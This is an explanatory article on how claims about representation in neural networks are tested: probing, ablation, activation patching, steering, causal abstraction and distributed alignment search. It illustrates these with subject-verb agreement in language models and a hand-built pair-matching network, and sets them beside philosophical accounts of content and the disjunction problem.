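# Validating Claims About Representation in Mechanistic Interpretability

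## What a claim about representation says and how networks are tested for it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program performs its task well. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network takes to get from an input to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps by examining and altering the network's internal states. Its findings are often claims about representation, for example that some part of a language model represents whether a noun is singular or plural, or which language a text is in. The experiments behind such claims follow a few standard patterns, but people disagree about what the claims mean.

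The word "mechanistic" has several meanings. Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image classifiers from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classification. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe four later uses. In the narrow technical use, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the network's intermediate states. A broader technical use covers any inspection of a network's internals. The third use refers to work by one community, which grew up around AI safety, and the fourth to all interpretability research. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve the word for work on the mechanisms by which networks generalise across a whole class of problems. The causal use matters most for claims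 about representation, because inspecting internal states cannot by itself show that any of them contributes to the output.

### Inside a language model

A language model might be given the words "The keys next to the counter" to continue. English requires "are", to agree with "keys", although the nearest noun is singular. Linguists call "counter" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and may cause the verb to agree with it instead of the subject. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, so an experimenter can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is".

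*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes how Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers, gets from a sentence to a verb. The model splits the text into tokens, which for common words are whole words, and looks up a list of 512 numbers for each token. These numbers, and all those the layers compute from them, are the model's activations. Each layer adds its results to a running total at every token's position, called the residual stream. Within a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Only attention, the layer's other part, moves information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones.

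Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query at position $j$ with the key at each position $i$ up to $j$, turns the results into weights $a_{ji}$ that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{i \le j} a_{ji} v_i$. The head therefore copies information from $i$ to $j$ when the query at $j$ closely matches the key at $i$.

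Solinsky and Pakhomov began with a hypothesis about how this machinery could produce agreement. In the example of the keys and the counter, the activations at "keys" would carry a mark of plurality, perhaps from the initial look-up onwards. In some later layer, an attention head's query at "counter", the last position, would match its key at "keys", and the head would copy the plural mark to "counter". The head's output matrix would convert it into a mark for plural verbs. When the model finally compares the activations at the last position with a stored vector for each vocabulary word, "are" would match better than "is".

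A feature is a direction, a subspace or a single unit in the activations that researchers propose as a meaningful variable. Single units are often poor candidates. Solinsky and Pakhomov, for example, mention a neuron in an image classifier that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Many researchers therefore look for directions. Some use a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour.

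### Vehicle and content

"Feature" has a second use, which causes confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word sometimes refers to something in the network, such as a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state represents. In the running example, the vehicle might be the position of the activations along some direction at "counter", and the content might be that the subject is plural. Researchers can ask where the vehicle is, or how many dimensions it has, without taking a view on its content.

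An experiment can also move a vehicle without moving its content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting an activation pattern from one model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. The pattern shifted Phi-3's output measurably towards the region associated with the source text, but when Phi-3 then generated text freely, that text diverged from the source's content. The paper therefore claims that a vehicle was transferred but makes no claim about shared meaning.

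### Four tests

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property off activations. The usual choice is a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) trained linear probes to separate singular from plural subjects, using 4,000 activation vectors from BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Hao and Linzen repeatedly removed that direction from the activations and trained a new probe, collecting up to eight directions that together span a "number subspace".

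Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what changes. Mean ablation replaces the component's activations with their average over many inputs. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces them with activations from one other input. For example, the experimenter runs the model on "The key next to the counter", stores a component's activations, and inserts them while the model processes "The keys next to the counter". If the component carries the subject's grammatical number, the model's preference should shift from "are" towards "is".

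Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, express the results of both tests as percentages. They work with pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" in the model pythia-1b, and define the agreement gap $G$ as the average log ratio of the probability of the verb that fits the first sentence to that of the verb that fits the second. The gap was 3.48 on the first sentence and −3.48 on the second. Mean ablation of their proposed circuit reduced the gap on the first sentence to 0.76, so the circuit is 78% "necessary" ((3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48). Inserting the circuit's activations from the second sentence into the first changed the gap from 3.48 to −2.29, which is 5.77 out of a possible 6.96, so the circuit is 83% "sufficient". Both words have a graded, technical meaning here, and 100% sufficiency would mean that the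 swap has the same effect as changing the noun itself.

Steering adds a vector to the activations to shift the output. In Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, the vector is just large enough to carry the activations to the mirror-image point on the other side of the average:

$$\tilde h = h - 2\,[(h-\mu)\cdot q]\,q$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at the last token, $\mu$ its average over prompts and $q$ a direction of length one. On "The key next to the cabinets" this reflection took the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman found one such direction in each of six language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

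Hao and Linzen reasoned that erasing number information would leave a model choosing the right verb about half the time, whereas reversing it would make the model nearly always choose the wrong one. Clean erasure is hard to achieve. In Schiffman's data, removing the direction lowered agreement scores to between 0.10 and 0.24, where 0.5 is chance. The prompts paired each subject with an attractor of the opposite number, so a likely explanation is that information about the attractor remained and favoured the wrong verb.

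### Four claims about one sentence

With these tests in hand, a researcher might assert any of the following about the activations at "counter" in some layer, in rising order of strength:

1. The number of the subject is decodable from them.
2. Changing them in a specified way changes the verb.
3. They play a particular role in computing the verb, namely carrying the subject's number to the place where the model selects it.
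4. They represent that the subject is plural.

A successful probe is evidence that information can be decoded from a model, but the model may not use that information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply nested a bracket was, but ablating the directions the probes had found for depth didn't change accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. In a similar network trained on subject–verb agreement, a probe for the subject's number was at least 99% accurate, but that accuracy alone doesn't show whether the verb depends on the directions the probe reads.

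The claim about changing the verb adds causal influence. Hao and Linzen's reflection at BERT's eighth layer raised the share of incorrect verb choices from 8.3% to 84.6%. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such a consistent reversal, and a control supports that reading. Moving the representations of words other than nouns and verbs along the number subspace did not hurt the model's predictions for those words, but moving them along random subspaces of the same size made its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about 53 times worse. The result still doesn't settle the nature of the influence, because a state that means "plural subject" and a later state that means "produce a plural verb" would both pass this test.

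Telling those two apart requires knowing what the state does between input and output. Yao and colleagues divide subject-verb agreement into three steps: storing the subject's number, moving it to the position just before the verb, and promoting the matching verb form. Their circuit has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the final position. One dimension of the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for essentially all of the head's effect. The circuit also worked on relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed when an adverb followed the usual sentence frame. Yao and colleagues selected some of the neurons by hand and do not regard the circuit as the model's complete mechanism, since a second head and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal.

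Details of a representation's role can correct a first guess about its content, such as the guess that a model stores grammatical number as a two-valued variable, singular or plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that plural features steered the verb well and singular features less well in Pythia-70m, with similar results in two larger models. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of the mark. The subject neurons in Yao and colleagues' circuit fit this account because they are highly active on plural subjects, but about as active on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns.

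A claim about content adds a standard of correctness. If the state represents that the subject is plural, then it is wrong whenever it occurs with a singular subject. This probably happens, since at the end of training pythia-1b still failed on about 5% of Yao and colleagues' sentence pairs, and the failures involved attractors of the opposite number. Suppose that "The key to the cabinets" sometimes puts the model into its plural state. We could describe the state as misrepresenting the subject, or as accurately representing "plural subject, or singular subject near a plural noun". Interchange interventions give the same results under both descriptions. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates it with a horse in poor light that triggers the brain state normally triggered by dogs. The paper's remedy is to look beyond causes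 to the function that a state serves within a larger system. Whether a language model has functions of the required kind is disputed.

### One word, several meanings

Many researchers use "represents" to mean something weaker than the claim of content. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts existing usage by four properties an internal state may have. The state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format the system could exploit, and the system may actually use it. The paper defines three levels from these properties.

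At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information about something, meaning that it statistically depends on it. By this definition, a person's heart rate represents excitement, and every hidden layer of a network represents the input. This usage is common in machine learning because it lets researchers compare the mathematical properties of layers without arguing over whether the layers "really" represent. However, it doesn't distinguish correct representations from incorrect ones. Someone wearing prism glasses that shift the visual world reaches to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system carries as much information about the object's location as before.

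Level 2 requires the information to be potentially useful, either because it bears on the system's goals or because its format is accessible. Researchers typically test for this with a linear probe. For example, neuroscientists say that a region of the primate visual system represents an object's category partly because a linear decoder can recover the category from that region but not from the retina, even though the retina's signals contain the information. At this level it becomes possible to call a representation wrong, but only relative to the investigator's assumptions about what the task is and what the rest of the system can read.

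At Level 3, the state must affect later processing or behaviour, and only an intervention can establish this directly. Baker and colleagues find this usage especially in philosophy and in parts of neuroscience, and some philosophers also require that the state has its role because of a history of selection. So a machine-learning researcher and a philosopher can agree on every fact about a model, including a probe result for "The keys next to the counter", and still disagree about whether the model represents grammatical number. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels. They also asked visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference how they think about representation and how they use the word in publications. Answers covered the whole range, and nobody reported using the word at a higher level in publications than in their own thinking. The poll was informal, but one would expect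 a gap in that direction if evidence that a state is used is harder to get than evidence that it carries information.

The levels do not correspond exactly to the four claims. A linear probe for number gives a Level 2 representation, and a successful swap or reflection gives a Level 3 one, but neither result determines what the state represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog, whose optic tectum responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey. Decades after that discovery, researchers still debate whether the tectum's state represents frog food or small moving things.

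Four views disagree about what, if anything, a state needs beyond its causal effects to represent that a sentence's subject is plural. On the causal-role view, having the right place in the computation is enough. The function-based view also requires a function or a history that makes some uses of the state correct and others mistaken. On the operational view, researchers should assert only what their measurements and interventions establish. The enactive view explains cognition without internal content.

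## The view that the right causal role makes a state a representation

On the causal-role view, a state represents something because of what causes it and what it causes within a working system. Philosophers have defended versions of this view since at least the 1970s. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies it to neural networks, where researchers can test causal claims far more directly than they can in a brain.

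The case for the view begins with the purpose of talking about representations, which is to understand how a network works. Researchers can already read and change every weight and activation in a network. These determine what the network does on each input, but they don't give a person much understanding of how it does it. An algorithm over familiar variables helps more, for example "find the subject's number, carry it to the verb, pick the matching form". Suppose experiments show that a state at "counter" depends on the subject and affects the verb just as the variable for the subject's number does in that algorithm. A researcher can then say what the model would have written if the subject had been singular, and can produce that outcome by changing the state. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to imagine what more an explanation of one precisely delimited behaviour of one network could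 provide.

The view also applies one standard to people, animals and machines. Psychologists sometimes show a child two pairs of objects, say two shapes and two faces, and ask whether the pairs are alike in that both contain identical items or both contain different ones. Suppose a three-year-old succeeds by working out whether the shapes are the same, then whether the faces have the same expression, and then comparing the results. This explanation implies that some state in her has the content "those two faces have the same expression". The state plausibly gets that content from the job it does in her solution, and a state in a network could do the same job.

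The causal role requirement is stricter than Level 1 in Baker and colleagues' scheme. Besides carrying information, the state must contribute to the output in a particular way. Some philosophers go further and hold that a state's content is nothing more than its role, a position called conceptual role semantics. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not commit to that position.

### Harding's three criteria

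Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed tests for claims of this kind. She divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which computes an activation vector $h(s)$ from an input $s$, and a downstream part, which computes the output from $h(s)$. The vehicle is the pattern of these vectors across all the inputs of a task. It represents a property $Z$, such as the subject's number, if it meets three criteria:

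- **Information:** the pattern carries information about $Z$.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation vector of a particular input to misrepresent $Z$.

Harding took the criteria from theories that otherwise disagree and regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts them as its definition.

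A successful probe establishes information. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the property and the activations:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $L$ is the probe's expected prediction loss. The inequality holds because no probe can have an expected loss below $H(Z \mid h)$. For example, if half the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is one bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about number.

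To test whether a model uses information about $Z$, an experimenter removes that information, leaves everything else in place, and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the downstream part of the model reads $Z$ from the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for it. A qualifying probe must be accurate, and one might also require it to be linear and no larger than its accuracy demands. An "ablate" intervention must make every qualifying probe for $Z$ less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Without the second condition, an intervention meant to remove the subject's number might scramble the model's analysis of the sentence structure, which would make its verb predictions worse even if it didn't use the subject's number.

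The output must also degrade in a way that fits the hypothesis. In an example Harding credits to an anonymous referee, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the intervention. If it gives each 50% afterwards, that supports the claim that it was using the subject's number. If it switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has changed something else. By this standard, Schiffman's ablation of the number direction was not clean, because it pushed agreement well below chance.

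The test for misrepresentation uses the opposite intervention, "correct", which moves the qualifying probes' predictions towards the true value of $Z$, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves in a fitting way, the original state misrepresented the input. Harding imagines that BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to a state that marks "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, shifting that state towards "noun" should raise the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical". If the network instead had no representation of word class at all, its activations would carry no information about word class across the task, so there would be nothing to correct.

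No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because nobody can train every qualifying probe or check every other property. Harding suggests training a sample of probes and comparing an intervention's side effects with those of random interventions of the same size, so the evidence for a representation is a matter of degree.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts most of this but raises two objections. The first is that Harding's criteria establish only that a system represents a property relative to a task, which makes the resulting claims less general. A model might count as representing grammatical number when it chooses verbs, but this would imply nothing about what it does when it translates. The second is that misrepresentation need not be a criterion, because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Harding includes the task because the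 network's output is better or worse relative to it, which makes sense of the idea that a state can be incorrect. She stipulates the task, so her tests don't require settling which task, if any, a language model has independently of human interpretation.

### Causal abstraction

The test for use does not show what the network does with the information on the way to the output. To find that out, a researcher needs to compare the network with a complete algorithm, step by step.

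Older accounts held that a physical system runs an algorithm if its states could be mapped to the algorithm's states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that such mappings are far too easy to find. David Chalmers responded by also requiring the causal relations among the system's parts to match those in the algorithm. Causal abstraction is a mathematical version of that requirement.

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and mechanisms, which compute each variable from others. For example, the algorithm for matching pairs has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the output $C$ does the same for $B_1$ and $B_2$. A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for each unit and mechanisms given by the weights.

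An intervention alters a mechanism. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, fixes a variable at a constant. For example, holding $B_2$ at 1 stops it from depending on $A_3$ and $A_4$, but $C$ still depends on $B_2$. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its constant from a run on another input. The base is the input whose run is altered, and the source is the input that supplies the constant.

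Geiger, Harding and Icard state the central condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

$L$ is the network (the low-level model) and $H$ is the algorithm (the high-level model). $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Run}$ computes the values of all the variables. The function $\tau$ translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The condition holds if, for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as running the algorithm with the translated intervention.

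Having the right causal role is a much stricter requirement than matching behaviour, because two systems can agree on every ordinary input and still respond differently when an experimenter changes an internal state.

The condition can be satisfied in two basic ways. The first, constructive abstraction, leaves out detail. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and a function that converts the group's values into values of that variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that any such assignment amounts to three operations: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. Merging values can improve an explanation. For example, if a bird will peck at any shade of red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson.

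Translation keeps all the detail but describes it with different variables, much as a map can use a north–south grid or a diagonal one. In a second circuit for matching pairs, $D_1$ records whether the first pair is the same, $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. No variable records whether the second pair is the same, but it is the same exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. A translation can therefore replace $D_2$ with a variable for the second pair, which gives the original algorithm. Interventions are again awkward, because to set $B_1$ to 1, an experimenter has to fix $D_1$ at 1 and also rewire $D_2$ to depend only on the last two inputs. Many people would deny that this circuit really compares the pairs separately, since $D_1$ has no effect on its output.

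Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a network implements an algorithm if and only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. An earlier version of their paper defended only a weaker principle, "no computation without abstraction", on which abstraction is necessary for computation but may not be sufficient. The wording echoes Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation", which makes representation a precondition of computation. The causal-role view is closer to the reverse. On this view, the network's causal structure determines which algorithms it implements, and the variables in those algorithms indicate which internal states could have content.

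The limit on which translations are "permitted" matters because, without one, a network that meets some mild conditions implements every algorithm for its task. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result and use prediction on new inputs to pick out the explanatory algorithms.

### A network that matches pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. With inputs of 0 or 1, the first hidden layer is

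$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

If the first two inputs are equal, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If they differ, one of the units is 1. The sum $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ is therefore 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it doesn't, and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1)$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

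$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,d_1 - 0.99\,d_2)$$

The paper omits the minus signs from the last two weights. Without them, the network would give the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ, and the corresponding formula in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts both terms. An output of 0 means "match" and a positive output means "no match". With the minus signs restored, $y = 0$ if both pairs are the same, and $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ if only one pair differs. If both differ, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0.

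To obtain the algorithm from this network, drop the second hidden layer, merge $h_1$ with $h_2$ and $h_3$ with $h_4$, and merge the values of each group into two. $B_1$ is 1 if $h_1 = h_2$ and 0 otherwise, and $B_2$ depends on $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way. These functions make up the alignment map. An interchange intervention can test it. Take (1,1,0,1) as the base and (1,0,0,0) as the source, and copy $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source into the base:

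| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no match |
| Source (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no match |
| Base with $h_1$, $h_2$ from source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | match |

The algorithm predicts this result. On the base, $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0, so $C$ is 0. On the source, $B_1$ is 0. Copying that value into the base makes both variables 0, so $C$ becomes 1. The network agrees with the algorithm on all 256 base-source pairs, because its later layers depend only on $d_1$ and $d_2$, and each swap changes one of these exactly as the algorithm requires.

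The network outputs "no match" on both original inputs but "match" after the swap, so the two units cannot simply be carrying the final answer from the source input. They carry something that the network still has to combine with information about the second pair. Swaps in ordinary subject–verb agreement can't separate "plural subject" from "produce a plural verb" in this way, because a plural subject always calls for a plural verb. An experimenter would need inputs on which the two lead to different outputs.

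### Distributed alignment search

In a network that has learned its weights through training, researchers can't expect each variable of an algorithm to have its own group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem in a network with two hidden units. It computes "and", so it should answer "true" only if both inputs are true. The algorithm they compare it with stores the first input in $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, then combines them. The network's first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

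$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, which is correct on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher pairs $V_1$ with $h_1$ and copies $h_1$ from the source (1,1) into the base (0,1). The algorithm's output should now be "true", since the first value has become true and the second already was. But the network computes $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$ and outputs "false". So it seems not to implement the algorithm, even though it solves the task.

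The choice of units causes the problem, because each unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden activations back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates $y_1$ and $y_2$ that equal the two inputs. The researcher can copy $y_1$ from the source, rotate the result back into the network's own units, and run the rest of the network. The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well an alignment does overall. For every combination of a base $b$ and $k$ sources, a researcher checks whether the network's output after the swap, translated by $\tau$, equals the algorithm's output after the matching swap. With $N$ possible inputs, the accuracy is

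$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^{k+1}} \sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k} \mathbf{1}\big[\tau(\text{network's output}) = \text{algorithm's output}\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the "and" network there are four inputs and so 16 combinations of a base and one source. Pairing $V_1$ with $h_1$ fails on only one of them, for an accuracy of 94%, while pairing it with $y_1$ gives 100%. The 94% looks better than it is, because the algorithm's answer is "false" in 12 of the 16 cases, and a network stuck on "false" would score 75%. In their main experiments, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used equal numbers of both answers, which puts chance at 50%.

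For a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it, as follows:

1. The researcher trains the network on its task and then freezes the weights.
2. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm and uses it to label a set of swaps. Each example consists of a base, one or more sources, the variables to swap, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap.
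3. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions to give each variable, and starts with some rotation matrix $R$.
4. For each example, the program runs the network on the base and the sources and rotates the activations at that layer. It replaces the dimensions assigned to each variable with those from its source, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network.
5. The program compares the network's output with the label and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the error. Only the rotation changes.

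In symbols, the activation vector that goes back into the network in the fourth step is

$$h' = R^{-1}\Big(P_0 R\,h_b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j R\,h_{s_j}\Big)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_{s_j}$ are the activations on the base and on source $j$, $P_j$ keeps only the dimensions assigned to variable $j$, and $P_0$ keeps the dimensions that belong to no swapped variable.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the matching-pairs task, which they call hierarchical equality. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples, using a random vector for each object, and it reached 100% accuracy on objects it had not encountered in training. They then compared three algorithms that all solve the task. One computes both equality relations and compares them. Another computes only the relation in the first pair as an intermediate step, and the last stores only the identity of the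 first object. As baselines, they searched through groups of neighbouring units without any rotation, and also took the learned rotation and replaced it with the closest assignment of single units. The accuracies at the first hidden layer were:

| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Learned rotation (best) | Search over groups of units | Closest single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
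| Relation in the first pair only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The algorithm that psychologists had proposed for people fits this network perfectly, but only after a rotation. A researcher who looked for it in individual units would have concluded that it was absent. The algorithm in the second row is a less detailed description of the same process rather than a competing one, because a network that computes both relations also computes the first.

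Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same swaps they used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. The perfect score of 1.00 came from a layer of 16 units with eight dimensions for each relation, so the two relations together took up the whole layer. With only one dimension per relation, the accuracy was 0.88. By the second hidden layer the best score for the two relations had dropped to 0.67, and by the third it was close to chance. A natural reading is that the network had by then begun to combine the two relations into its answer.

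Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the dimensions for "the first pair is the same" stored the objects' identities. If they did, a second rotation within those dimensions should isolate the first object's identity, and swapping that part should have the predicted effect. The swaps had that effect 50% or 51% of the time, which is chance. They conclude that the network encodes the relation between the objects but not the objects themselves.

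This check gave a different result in a language model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction of the implication, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. An algorithm with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second achieved an accuracy of 1.00 at the ninth layer. But the dimensions for entailment split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98. The apparent representation of a relation between the words was actually the identities of the two words, stored separately. A perfect score for an algorithm therefore doesn't establish what its variables represent in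 the network, and testing a more detailed algorithm can change the interpretation.

Another check used networks with random weights, which perform the matching task at chance. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random layer contains many accidental structures that the search can exploit. High accuracy is therefore stronger evidence when the layer is small relative to the input.

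Distributed alignment search also requires the researcher to guess how many dimensions each variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this step with a version that learns the boundaries between variables along with the rotation. The paper applies this version to the language model Alpaca on the task of classifying whether a price lies between two numbers.

### From causal role to content

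None of this assigns content yet. An alignment map pairs two units with a variable called $B_2$, but the variable's name doesn't make the units about faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard assign content in two stages, one for the algorithm and one for the network.

They assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and set aside the hard question of how that content arises. Let $A_3$ and $A_4$ represent the expressions on two faces, with 1 for smiling, and let $C$ represent the answer. Given this assumption, $B_2$ meets Harding's criteria for representing that the faces have the same expression. It carries the information, because when the algorithm runs normally, $B_2$ is 1 exactly when the expressions match. The algorithm uses the information, because $C$ is correct only if $B_2$ is. $B_2$ can also misrepresent. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets $B_2$ to 0, then $B_2$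 is wrong, and the answer will be wrong too as long as $B_1$ is right.

The network then inherits this content through the alignment map. In the hand-built network, $h_3$ and $h_4$ together represent whether the two faces have the same expression, because they have the causal relations that $B_2$ summarises. The content depends on what the inputs record. If the last two inputs recorded how two coins had landed, the same units with the same weights would represent whether the coins landed the same way up.

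In a trained network, the rotation makes the vehicle more abstract, because no unit or group of units corresponds to $B_2$. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the vehicle could be a set of points in the space of possible activations, such as all the points on one side of a boundary. This doesn't work for the circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$, where setting $B_1$ requires rewiring a mechanism, so there they identify the vehicle by the operation that puts the circuit into the relevant condition. The circuit counts as representing that the first pair is the same if performing the operation for "same" would leave its behaviour unchanged. This account is consistent, but it stretches the ordinary idea that a representation is a state one could find inside the system.

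Misrepresentation is harder to account for in a network than in an algorithm. A network might follow the matching algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which puts it into the state that normally goes with identical ones, so that it gives the wrong answer. A second algorithm, with an exception written in for that pair, fits this network exactly, so under the strict definition the network implements the second algorithm and not the first. Its state then correctly represents "the same, or this particular pair", which is the disjunction problem again. This rules out what seems the natural explanation of the error, that the network misrepresents the objects as the same.

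Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation. If a larger system treats the network's answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simpler algorithm describes the behaviour that the network is being corrected towards. Simpler algorithms may also be more useful for prediction. Both replies rely on more than how closely an algorithm fits the network's present causal structure. If closeness of fit were the only standard, the algorithm with the exception would always be the better explanation, and no state would misrepresent anything during the network's normal operation.

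## The view that content also needs a function or a history

Geiger, Harding and Icard had to appeal to something besides a network's present causal structure, such as a larger system that corrects its answers, to say that the network misrepresents its input. The function-based view includes something of this kind in the definition of content. A state represents what it has the function of representing, and it can fail to perform that function. Much of the view's appeal comes from a problem about error that Jerry Fodor posed in the 1980s.

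### The disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, which leaves too many candidates. When someone sees a dog, the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all help to cause the resulting brain state, and the theory gives no reason to pick the dog. The theory also implies that the state is never wrong, because a horse that triggers it in poor light is another of its causes and so would also be something it represents.

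If "The key to the cabinets" puts a language model into its plural state, the state is wrong on the reading "the subject is plural" but right on the reading "a nearby noun is plural". On the second reading, the mistake happens later, when the model picks a verb to agree with the wrong noun. But if a good model stays out of the plural state on most such sentences, the second reading counts those successes as errors, because a plural noun is nearby each time. A contrived disjunction, "the subject is plural, or this is one of the sentences that confuse this model", attributes no errors to the state, because it is defined to match the state's causes.

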